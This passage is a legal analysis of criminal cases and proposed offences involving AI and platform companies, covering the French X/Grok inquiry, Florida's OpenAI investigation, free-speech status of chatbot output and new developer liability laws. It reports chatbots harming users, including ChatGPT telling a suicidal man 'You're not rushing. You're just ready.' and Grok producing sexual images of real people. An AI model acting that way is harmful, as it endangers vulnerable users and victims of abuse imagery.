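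Éric Bothorel, the member of parliament whose complaint had started the case, replied, "There is no freedom without responsibility and oversight." His reply does not address the objection to the experts, which is reasonable in Chavalarias's case because someone who campaigns for people to leave a service is a poor choice to decide whether its owners have rigged it. That objection justifies appointing somebody else, but not withholding the algorithm from every expert.

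The objection was stronger in 2025, when the case was still a preliminary inquiry, because French suspects have little say over experts at that stage. Investigating judges took over in May 2026. When they order an expert report, the parties normally have ten days to request different questions or an additional expert. X would have to become a party to use this right. Being placed under formal investigation, which X is resisting, would make it a party and help it contest the evidence.

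French and American law protect companies in different places:

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an office | In a preliminary inquiry, the occupant's consent or a judge's permission, which is available if the offence carries at least three years in prison; investigating judges can order searches themselves | Normally a judge's warrant, based on probable cause and describing what investigators may take |
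| Demanding documents | Police or prosecutors can write directly to the company; the fine for an individual who refuses is up to €3,750, and five times that for a company | A subpoena, which the company can ask a court to narrow or cancel; defying a court order to comply is contempt |
| A company's right not to incriminate itself | Unsettled, and much stronger for answers than for existing documents | None under the federal constitution |
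| A manager's right to silence | Yes | Yes, but it does not cover company records that the manager holds |
| Advice from in-house lawyers | Little protection from criminal investigators | Generally confidential |

The US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so OpenAI cannot refuse Florida's subpoena on the ground that its safety policies might incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a manager must hand over company records even if they incriminate the manager personally. Sam Altman could refuse to testify about GPT-4o's launch, but OpenAI would still have to produce his emails about it in response to a valid subpoena.

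X's self-incrimination argument has slightly more support in European case law. The European Court of Human Rights found against France in *Funke* (1993), after customs officers prosecuted a man for not producing bank statements that they only believed to exist. In *de Légé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the court said that a state may compel someone to hand over existing documents if the authorities know about them and are not on a fishing expedition. X's algorithm certainly exists, so the argument is weak against an order to hand it over. It would be stronger against an order telling engineers to explain why they changed the ranking.

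The request for real-time data about all posts is easier to criticise because it covers millions of people who are not suspected of anything. A sample from the weeks around the alleged change would probably have answered the prosecutors' question. X still publicly refused to comply at all, and the fine for refusing would be trivial for a company of its size. That may be one reason the gendarmes eventually searched its office. X called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theatre", according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026).

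### What prosecutors say in public

Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face a murder charge "if ChatGPT were a person" sounds like a verdict. He is a Republican and a former chief of staff to Governor Ron DeSantis, who appointed him in 2025. He was up for election in 2026, so he had an obvious interest in a case that brings national attention.

American law tolerates much of this. Most states elect their attorneys general, and prosecutors are not expected to be as neutral as judges. Professional rules restrict public statements that are likely to prejudice a trial or needlessly increase condemnation of an accused person, but the usual remedy is careful jury selection or moving the trial. OpenAI could add that Uthmeier also told reporters he was not certain the company was criminally liable, but that statement also helps him because it suggests he had not made up his mind.

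Phoenix Ikner, who is still awaiting trial, has more to fear from the publicity. The Florida Attorney General's Office called him "the gunman who opened fire at Florida State University last year" in its announcement, stating as fact what another Florida prosecutor still has to prove.

OpenAI's more practical complaint is that Uthmeier's office is investigating it for a crime while suing it for money. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to run civil and criminal cases side by side, but suggested that the result might be different if officials brought the civil case only to collect evidence for the criminal one. Florida's civil suit has substantial claims of its own, so this exception probably does not apply. The greater risk is that prosecutors will use criminal subpoenas to help the state's civil lawyers, which they should not do. OpenAI can ask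 a judge to limit who sees what it hands over.

Johanna Brousse's book *Cybercombattante* came out on 2 September 2026, while the judges in Paris were still working on the case. Besides calling for Musk's formal investigation, she recounts her struggle with him and writes that she has "much more to lose than to gain", according to extracts that Noude cites.

Her office had formally made the same request in May, so the book does not reveal a hidden opinion. Calling for a formal investigation also differs from declaring someone guilty. The European Court of Human Rights made that distinction in *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), after senior police officers had told a press conference that a newly arrested man was one of the instigators of a murder. Under the French code of criminal procedure, prosecutors may publish objective facts about a case but may not comment on whether the charges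 are well founded.

Even so, publishing the book was unwise. When a prosecutor sells a personal account of a fight with a suspect, the suspect's lawyers can easily question the prosecutor's motives, whatever the book contains. That argument is of little use in France, where the law does not let a defendant challenge a prosecutor for bias. The safeguard there is that independent judges now decide what happens to Musk. But his lawyers could quote the book to any foreign court that had to consider a French warrant.

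French politicians have made the prosecutors' job harder. AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election. Bothorel belongs to President Macron's party, and Barrot to a party allied with it. Neither man controls the judges, but X can point out that the government regards its owner as a political opponent and that the case began with a complaint about political content.

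### When an investigation is itself a punishment

American courts have recently become more willing to stop a state investigation before it produces any charge. One example is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, had reported that X placed companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and on the day X sued, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a consumer-protection investigation of Media Matters. He then demanded documents about the group's funding, its reporting and its communications about Musk's purchase of X.

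To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that Paxton's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that he had acted because of the speech. The trial judge found that motive in Paxton's public statements, in which he had called the group "radical" and "anti-free speech" and urged other attorneys general to investigate it. Staff described articles that editors had declined to publish since Paxton's demand arrived. The appeal judges upheld an order blocking the demand.

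The ruling is narrower than it looks because Paxton did not dispute that his inquiry was retaliatory. Paxton won an earlier case brought by Twitter, now X, which he had investigated after it banned Donald Trump. The Ninth Circuit rejected the company's claim in 2022 because its evidence of chilled speech was too vague.

A federal inquiry into Media Matters raised similar issues. Investigators demanded the group's studies of social-media advertising and all the data and code needed to replicate them, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). A trial judge blocked the demand in August 2025. Officials in Paris asked X for similar material, which puts X in an awkward position because it benefited when Texas investigated Media Matters, its critic, and now complains that French officials are using an investigation to punish speech.

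The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) made it easier to bring such a claim. New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from a Christian group that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion, including the names and employers of many donors. His office had received no complaints from the public about the group. All nine justices agreed that the group could challenge the demand in federal court before a state court enforced it, because donors might stay away as soon as they learned of the subpoena. (Platkin now leads the private firm that is suing SpaceX for Virginia and Oregon.)

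The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, but Sidley expects the ruling to help other recipients of demands from state attorneys general (*Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, 2026). King & Spalding thinks it will be most useful where a demand burdens speech or association (*First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

OpenAI would struggle to use either ruling against Florida's published subpoena. The subpoena seeks a list of people who work on ChatGPT rather than a list of donors to a cause. Uthmeier also said he was investigating because of a shooting, whereas Paxton had attacked an organisation for its politics and its journalism. Both rulings concerned civil demands, and federal judges are especially reluctant to interfere once a state has begun a criminal prosecution.

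Overbreadth is a simpler objection than retaliation because it does not depend on motive. The published list covers only a few policies, three dates and public statements about one shooting, so a judge would probably find little to cut. A later demand for every user conversation that mentioned a gun would be much easier to challenge.

### The American refusal

French investigators need mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure for obtaining evidence from another state, to reach people and records in the United States. On 18 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to provide it. The department's Office of International Affairs rejected several requests, including one for interviews with Musk and X executives, in a letter to the French justice ministry. Reuters reports that the letter was dated 17 April.

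The two-page letter called the case a "politically charged criminal proceeding". It accused France of using criminal law to control "a public square for the free expression of ideas", contrary to the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" how a social media company does business. An xAI official told reporters that the company was "grateful".

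The Paris prosecutors answered that they had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees the separation of powers and judicial independence (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). Their first claim is plausible, since the letter went to the ministry. Their appeal to independence was a less complete answer, because French prosecutors rank below the justice minister, and in *Moulin v. France* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights held that they were not independent enough to review someone's detention. Since 2013, though, the minister has been barred from giving them instructions in individual cases. The prosecutors strengthened their position in May by handing the case to investigating judges, whose independence is not in doubt.

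The treaty between the two countries lets either refuse help that would harm its essential interests, so France cannot easily compel the department to reverse its decision. The letter's argument has some merit as applied to the algorithm. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, at least where the platform was applying its own content rules. The complaint about regulation through prosecution is also hard to dismiss, because the French prosecutors talked of bringing X into "compliance".

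The argument is much weaker for CSAM, which is not an exchange of ideas and which the Justice Department prosecutes in the United States. The department could have helped with that part of the case and refused the rest, but it did not make this distinction in the passages that the Wall Street Journal published.

### What France can do without help

The judges still have a route to a trial:

1. **Gather evidence elsewhere.** They have the material that gendarmes seized in February, and they can question staff in Paris and examine public posts. An EU regulation that took effect in August 2026 also lets them order a service provider's office in another member state to produce users' data, even if the provider stores it outside the EU. X's European company is in Dublin. These orders cover subscriber details and communications, not the source code of an algorithm.
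2. **Summon the suspects.** Judges normally give between ten days' and two months' notice. A suspect who attends has a lawyer, can stay silent and can argue against formal investigation.
3. **Issue a warrant if they stay away.** After hearing the prosecutor's opinion, a judge can issue an arrest warrant for someone who lives abroad if the suspected offence carries a prison sentence. If the police search for the person without success, French law treats that person as under formal investigation so that the judge can finish the case. This is the substitute that the prosecutors requested on 6 May.
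4. **Circulate the warrant.** Other EU countries would generally have to act on a European arrest warrant. Interpol might decline to circulate a request that it considered political.
5. **Order a trial.** The judges can send the case to a criminal court if they find enough evidence. The court can try absent defendants, and their lawyers can speak for them. Someone convicted without having known of the hearing can demand a new trial, but Musk could hardly claim that the case had escaped his notice.
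6. **Enforce the judgment in France.** The state can collect a fine from a convicted company's French assets.

A suspect who attends and is placed under formal investigation gets access to the file and can ask the judges to annul evidence. A suspect who stays away may not get these rights, because French courts have generally denied them to fugitives. Musk's lawyers would argue that he is not a fugitive, since his whereabouts are known.

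A warrant is of little use against the three companies. Nobody can arrest a company, and French law allows only the same compulsion against its representative as against a witness. The judges would need to summon each company properly and proceed in its absence.

France cannot make Musk or Yaccarino answer questions while they remain in the United States. The extradition treaty does not oblige the American government to surrender its own citizens, and American courts do not normally enforce foreign criminal penalties. Uren notes that Pavel Durov, by contrast, is a French citizen, and advises against Musk visiting Paris.

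The refusal most limits the evidence of intent, because the messages that would show what managers knew about CSAM or Grok's filters are probably on American servers or held by people who work in the United States. French law lets investigators use a computer in a searched office to reach data stored abroad, but only within the limits of international agreements. Brussels Signal reports that the French authorities had shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York. The attorneys general could use the material in their own cases, but they cannot order Musk to answer French investigators' questions.

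### Are outputs protected speech?

The Justice Department assumed that the French case was about speech. American courts have not settled whether Grok's and ChatGPT's outputs are speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a civil suit in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Garcia sued the developer and Google, and they argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

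In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, and she said the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She let the product claims proceed, but only so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

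Two later rulings dealt with related questions but did not decide who, if anyone, is speaking when a chatbot answers a question. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The plaintiff had used AI to make a parody of a campaign video, and the judge treated the parody as the plaintiff's speech. The following month, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit declined to treat every personalised feed as expression, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works and what it conveys.

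Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally cover an AI model's answers. They base this on the rights of the company, which shapes how the model answers, and on users' rights to obtain information and to use AI to compose what they want to say. They do not claim that the model has rights of its own.

Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that because a developer builds a model that can output almost anything, a particular answer does not express anything the developer wanted to communicate. He also warns that full free-speech protection would make it very hard for legislatures to regulate dangerous outputs.

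Salib has the better argument about the company's own rights. Nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT was answering Ikner, so it is odd to describe the answer as OpenAI's message. Claiming the answer as its own speech is also risky for a company, because prosecutors must show that the output was the company's own act, and Section 230 does not protect a company's own content. The argument about users' rights is stronger because it does not depend on who the author is. People have good reasons to ask how a shotgun works, and a government that punished every accurate answer would deprive them of lawful information.

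A free speech defense would not necessarily succeed, because the First Amendment does not protect speech that someone intends as help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion only, that it intended to help criminals. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) that a law may punish speech that intentionally solicits or facilitates a crime.

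The free speech defence matters much more to a manslaughter charge than to the murder theory in Florida, which requires prosecutors to prove intent anyway. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it did not want to discourage the exchange of ideas. If carelessness cannot support a civil claim over a dangerous book, a prosecutor will have difficulty using it to convict someone over a model's factual answer.

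The best reply to the comparison with a book is that ChatGPT received a series of questions from one person and adapted its answers to them, which a book cannot do. A prosecutor could therefore describe the crime as a failure to detect danger rather than the publication of facts about guns. Conway's distinction between design and ideas supports that approach, but the distinction is hard to apply when the only proposed remedy is that the model should have produced different words.

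French judges have less reason to ask whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets states restrict it for listed purposes if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has also rejected claims by Holocaust deniers, including Roger Garaudy in 2003, as an abuse of the convention. The free-speech objection is much stronger in Turkey. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the same court found that the country's special penalty for insulting the president was incompatible with free expression. A prosecution over Grok's insults would face that problem even if a person had written them.

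### CSAM and threats

The argument over machine speech makes little difference to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the US Constitution does not protect such images even when a human makes them. The US Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban sexual material made with real children whether or not it is legally obscene. The court's main reason was the harm to the children, which does not depend on who or what produced a copy.

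The law on wholly generated images is more complicated. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography because no child had been abused to make it. Prosecutors therefore usually rely on two narrower rules. A 2003 law lets them bring charges over obscene images of children, real or not. They can also bring charges over images that use an identifiable child's face or body, and appeal courts have generally upheld these convictions because the images harm a real child. The second rule is more relevant to Grok because many of the alleged images started with a photograph of a real person.

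The one known gap is private possession at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on a 1969 obscenity ruling to dismiss a charge against Steven Anderegg for privately possessing obscene generated images in his home. The judge left the charges of producing and distributing them in place, and the government appealed. A company that generates images and sends them to customers could not use that exception. Florida has been prosecuting individuals without first settling how the law treats machine speech. Uthmeier's office cites a 135-year sentence for a man whose collection of CSAM included some generated images.

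Threats also fall outside the First Amendment, whether a person or a machine writes them. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A user who asks a chatbot to write a threat and then sends it can meet that test. If a chatbot threatens its own user without being asked, the threat is still unprotected, but prosecutors may have nobody to convict of making it.

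## New offences proposed for AI developers, 2025 and 2026

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed holding AI companies criminally liable when their chatbots take part in crimes. He said in a statement that a chatbot cannot face charges but "the corporation that designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription can" (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026).

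Legislators in Tennessee, Washington and London had already been working on offences for the makers of AI systems. The texts differ most in what a prosecutor would have to prove about the company:

- A design offence punishes making a tool for a harmful purpose. The crime is complete once the tool exists, even if nobody uses it.
- A knowledge offence punishes offering a product while knowing that it does harm, or consciously ignoring signs that it does.
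- A result offence applies once harm has followed, and requires much less proof of what anyone at the company knew or wanted.

| Text | Kind | Prohibited act | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida proposal | Result | Owning, controlling or distributing an AI system that takes part in a crime | Not specified | Fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor, possibly suspension of business | No bill text published |
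| Tennessee Senate Bill 1493 | Design | Training AI to do any of eight things, including supporting homicide | Knowledge | 60 years in prison | Legislators replaced the offence with a study |
| Tennessee House Bill 1951, AI provision | Result | Making available an AI system that encourages a suicide | Negligence | 12 years in prison | Senators removed the provision |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, sections 72 and 99 | Design | Making or supplying tools for generating CSAM or nude images of real people | The tool must be for that use | 5 years in prison for CSAM tools | Enacted; section 72 not in force in late August 2026 |
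| US GUARD Act | Knowledge | Offering the public a chatbot that sexually exploits minors or induces them to violence or suicide | Knowledge or recklessness | Fine of $250,000 per offence | Awaiting a Senate vote |

### Florida's proposal

Uthmeier wants the law to cover any company that has practical control over an AI system's design, training or safety settings, or that distributes one. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* (2026) adds that practical control includes control over making the system available to users in Florida. A company could therefore be liable for a model it licensed from someone else. Espy reports that the law might also apply to social media companies that use AI.

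Nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced it, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (The Capitolist, 2026) points out that his office also did not say what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. That detail matters most, because the need to prove that a helper intended the crime makes a murder charge against OpenAI so difficult.

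Public descriptions of the Florida proposal suggest two different laws. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* uses the phrase "aid or abet". Aiding or abetting requires intent under current Florida law, so a court would have to find that someone at the company had that intent or decide that software can have it. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also describes a company as liable if its product "participates in a crime". If that is the test, prosecutors might need to show only that the chatbot helped and that the company controlled it.

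The US Supreme Court rejected a similar approach to books in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. The court reasoned that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. A developer that was automatically guilty whenever an answer helped a criminal would have a similar reason to make its model refuse lawful questions about guns or chemistry. The precedent may not apply, since courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. Florida's legislators could still avoid much of the risk by requiring recklessness.

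Uthmeier could propose a new offence without conceding that the existing ones are useless. The same day, he said that he was still investigating OpenAI and expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week. American courts also give little weight to a later proposal when they interpret an older statute. But Florida can already prosecute companies, so the main thing a new offence could add is a way to convict one without proving that somebody there wanted the crime. Uthmeier would need that less if he were confident of proving intent. The new offence could not help him with the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to apply new crimes to past conduct.

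Florida's legislators have been quicker to punish users than companies. In March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law making the creation of AI-generated CSAM a second-degree felony. *SB 1344* (Florida Senate, 2026), which would have required companion chatbots to check users' ages, died in committee the same month, even though it treated violations as unfair trade practices rather than crimes. The next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

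### Tennessee's two bills

Tennessee's legislators considered two offences for AI companies in 2026 and enacted neither. State Senator Becky Massey filed the harsher bill in December 2025. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. These included encouraging or supporting suicide or criminal homicide, but also things many chatbots do every day, such as providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being.

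The bill would have made every violation a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder in Tennessee, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison. Anyone harmed could also have sued for $150,000 without proving the amount of the loss, and a judge could have ordered the company to shut the system down until it fixed the problem. The bill also covered companies that built a language model knowing that someone else would use it to teach a chatbot. National Law Review objected that the bill would turn "routine design features" into serious crimes.

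The bill was badly matched to the harms that prompted it. On the most natural reading, the homicide clause would have applied to almost no one, because developers do not normally train models to support homicide. They train them to answer questions, and some of the answers help a killer. The companionship clauses would have applied to many developers, because developers deliberately train chatbots to sound human and respond warmly.

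The Senate Judiciary Committee voted seven to none in March to recommend the bill with amendments, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2025). On 23 April both chambers removed the offence. Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026) explains that senators first replaced it with an advisory council, but then accepted the House's plan for a study by TACIR, a state commission that advises on policy. The governor signed that version in May, and the study is due by the end of January 2027.

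TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) includes interviews with prosecutors, AI companies and mental health experts. It also mentions a federal executive order intended to override most state regulation of AI, with an exception for child safety. The exception is useful to Tennessee, whose study focuses on children, but would not cover a Florida law about adults planning shootings.

The other bill was about people who push someone towards suicide. As introduced, it included a felony for the owner of an AI system that encouraged a user to attempt suicide. According to Legilist's *HB 1951* (2026), the user must also have told the system of an intention to die, and the owner must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the system could respond in this way and negligently left it accessible.

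This result offence was more carefully drawn than the one Uthmeier described. It required fault as well as a suicide or an attempt, and it covered only conversations in which the danger was explicit. It would still have exposed companies to prosecution for negligence, a low standard for a crime carrying up to 12 years in prison. Senators removed the AI provision on 9 March. The law that passed creates a felony of coercive suicide, which Tennessee House GOP's *Rep. Ryan Williams passes bill to criminalize coercive suicide* (2026) describes as including "intentionally encouraging or aiding" a suicide. A prosecutor who wanted to use it against a developer would therefore still have to find a person who meant the suicide to happen.

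### British offences for image tools

Britain has gone furthest with design offences. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse (*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026)). Possessing or supplying such a tool is also an offence. A separate offence covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "nudification" tools, which generate nude or sexual images of real people, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Ministers added this offence after Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment (Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

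These offences let police act before anyone generates an image. A British prosecutor could charge a person who retrains a general image model on abuse images and sells it, without having to trace any image that a buyer made with it. France's 2024 sexual deepfake offence, by contrast, applies only when someone shares the content with others.

The offences are much less suited to a general product. Grok's image editor could undress strangers in photos, but xAI offered it for editing images of all kinds. A prosecutor would probably need evidence that someone made or adapted the tool for sexual images, such as an internal instruction or a feature advertised for that purpose. This protects developers whose models have lawful uses, but the British offences might therefore not have applied to xAI in the January 2026 scandal.

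A ban on possession could obstruct safety work, since a company may need to test an abusive tool to learn how to stop others from building one. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess these tools for testing. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences.

The Act also makes it an offence to run an internet service intending to create child sexual exploitation content. Senior executives can be liable if their company commits that offence with their consent or connivance, but not merely for failing to notice a problem.

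The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that it expected the Act to take effect on 29 June. But in late August the official text, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026), still marked the section on CSAM tools as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

### The GUARD Act

In the US Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would create an offence that depends on what the developer knew. The criminal provisions cover nearly any chatbot open to the public, except those limited to a narrow subject. The bill's better-known ban on AI companions for people under 18 carries only civil penalties.

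The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), as approved by the Judiciary Committee, would create two offences for offering the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it does certain things to minors. The first concerns sexually explicit conduct and material. The second applies if the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out imminent violence or homicide. Neither carries a prison sentence, so federal law would class both as infractions, the lowest grade of offence. Under Tennessee's training bill, sentences started at 15 years.

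Senators narrowed the bill in committee. The original covered anyone who designed or developed a chatbot, and the sexual offence required only that the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, as every capable chatbot does to some degree. The new wording requires knowledge or recklessness about what the chatbot actually does, which a prosecutor could prove with complaints from parents or internal reports of real conversations. The House version, the *GUARD Act* (2026) from Representative Blake Moore's office, keeps the broader wording and the original maximum fine of $100,000.

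Even the narrower text leaves a lot for judges to decide. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will occasionally say something terrible to a child, and the bill does not specify how often that must happen before the company is reckless to keep it running. The bill also leaves unclear whether an "offense" means each release of the chatbot or each child it harms. A $250,000 fine for each release would hardly matter to a large developer, but the total could become enormous if the fine applied to each child. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider parts of the bill's language too broad.

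The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. More recently, senators have worked on allowing civil suits. In November they hoped to use the annual defence bill to let more victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated sexual exploitation, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The Senate had also passed a bill in January to allow suits over sexual deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up.

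An Ohio bill would also let the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation from companies whose chatbots suggest self-harm (Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm*, 2025). Italy's AI law of September 2025 directed the government to draft offences for failing to adopt safety measures when the failure puts lives in concrete danger. Such an offence could punish carelessness even if no one had died.

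### A gunman's questions under the new offences

The following hypothetical is close to the public facts of the FSU case. A 20-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot when a campus building is busiest and how to take the safety off a shotgun, then kills someone there. The chatbot answers accurately and does not encourage him. Nobody at the company sees the conversation until afterwards.

The company is almost certainly not guilty of a design offence. The British offences cover only images, and even a similar offence for tools made to plan attacks would not cover a product that people mostly use for homework and email. Tennessee's bill did mention homicide, and prosecutors could have argued that "otherwise support" includes giving useful answers. But they would still have had to show that the company knowingly trained the chatbot to support killings, and general training to be helpful is weak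 evidence of that.

The GUARD Act would not apply either, because the gunman is an adult and the chatbot did not solicit, induce or coerce him. A broader knowledge offence might cover a company that knew its chatbot was giving practical help to users who showed signs of planning violence. The company would have a good defence if this was the first such conversation it could have known about, but not if it had already investigated several similar attacks and left the same weakness in place.

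Under a result offence like Florida's, the company could be guilty even in the first case. Uthmeier said that AI "answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place", which suggests that factual answers would count as taking part. Such a law would be easy to enforce, but unless legislators added a defence for reasonable precautions, it would treat a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly like one that had ignored every warning. It would help to require, as Tennessee's suicide bill does, that the user first reveal his intention to the chatbot, because the company could not then be guilty merely for answering a question about opening hours.

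A knowledge offence fits the complaint against OpenAI best. Uthmeier mainly accuses executives of knowing about a danger and carrying on for profit, and a court can test that with documents. But to cover the FSU conversation, legislators would have to include adults and factual assistance, which would bring back the free-speech problem.

### The letters of 3 December

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent warning letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, including all five of New York City's district attorneys. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes their requests.

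The prosecutors asked for five safeguards. Chatbots should refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun or buy one without a background check. When a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis protocol that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation a role play. Human reviewers should check high-risk conversations about guns, and companies should refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Companies should also publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them continually.

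The letters cited the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and two suicides. ChatGPT had told one of the two people who died by suicide, a 23-year-old Texas man, "You're not rushing. You're just ready." The prosecutors criticised OpenAI for having no policy that required it to alert the police when users reveal a plan to harm others. They did not include the FSU shooting among their examples.

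None of this is binding. Prosecutors cannot create a crime by letter, and a company that declines the request has not broken the law by declining. But after another shooting, a prosecutor could use the letter to argue that the company knew of the danger. American evidence rules generally allow a document for this purpose even if it cannot prove that its own claims are true. The prosecutor would have to establish several things:

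1. Someone with authority over the chatbot's safeguards read the letter before the shooting.
2. The gunman's conversation fitted the danger it described. A user who had spoken of suicide and then asked about shotguns would fit well. One who asked only when a building was busy would not.
3. The company could have adopted the safeguard and had no good reason for refusing. Privacy or a high rate of false alarms might be a good reason, especially for reports to the police.
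4. The safeguard would probably have prevented the death.

With that evidence, the letter could help prove recklessness. In New York, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, so the five district attorneys could already try to charge that offence. The letter would be much less useful for a charge of aiding murder, since the prosecution of FedEx failed even though the company had been warned repeatedly.

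A company can improve its position by explaining in its reply which safeguards it has adopted, which it has rejected and what its tests found, which creates a record that it took the risk seriously. But the reply will also make it harder to claim later that nobody at the company had understood the problem.

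## What the companies changed after prosecutors acted

Telegram changed more after its founder's arrest than any AI developer is known to have changed while under investigation. French police arrested Pavel Durov on 24 August 2024. Telegram's privacy policy at the time said it would give the authorities a user's phone number and IP address only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect. On 23 September, Durov announced that the company would do the same for users suspected of other crimes that broke its rules.

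Telegram publishes how many legal requests it fulfils. For France, it fulfilled 4 in the first quarter of 2024, 6 in the second, 210 in the third, when the arrest took place, and 673 in the fourth. For the United States, it fulfilled 14 in the first nine months of the year and 900 over the whole year.

Durov instead attributed the European increase to more authorities using the contact point required by the Digital Services Act. That probably explains some of it, because the figures count requests fulfilled, not requests received, and police who had given up on Telegram may have started asking again. But the act does not apply in the United States, where the number rose just as sharply. Telegram had also been fulfilling more than 2,000 Indian requests a quarter before the arrest, so it could already answer police but had mostly not done so for France. The arrest is the most likely reason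 for the change. The other main pressure on Telegram was also a criminal investigation, which South Korean police had opened in early September into whether the company had abetted the spread of sexual deepfakes.

When a company hands over a phone number, police can use it to find a drug dealer or someone who shared an abuse image, but by then the drugs have been sold and the image is in circulation. Disclosing more records also addresses only the part of the French case against Durov that concerns ignoring the authorities.

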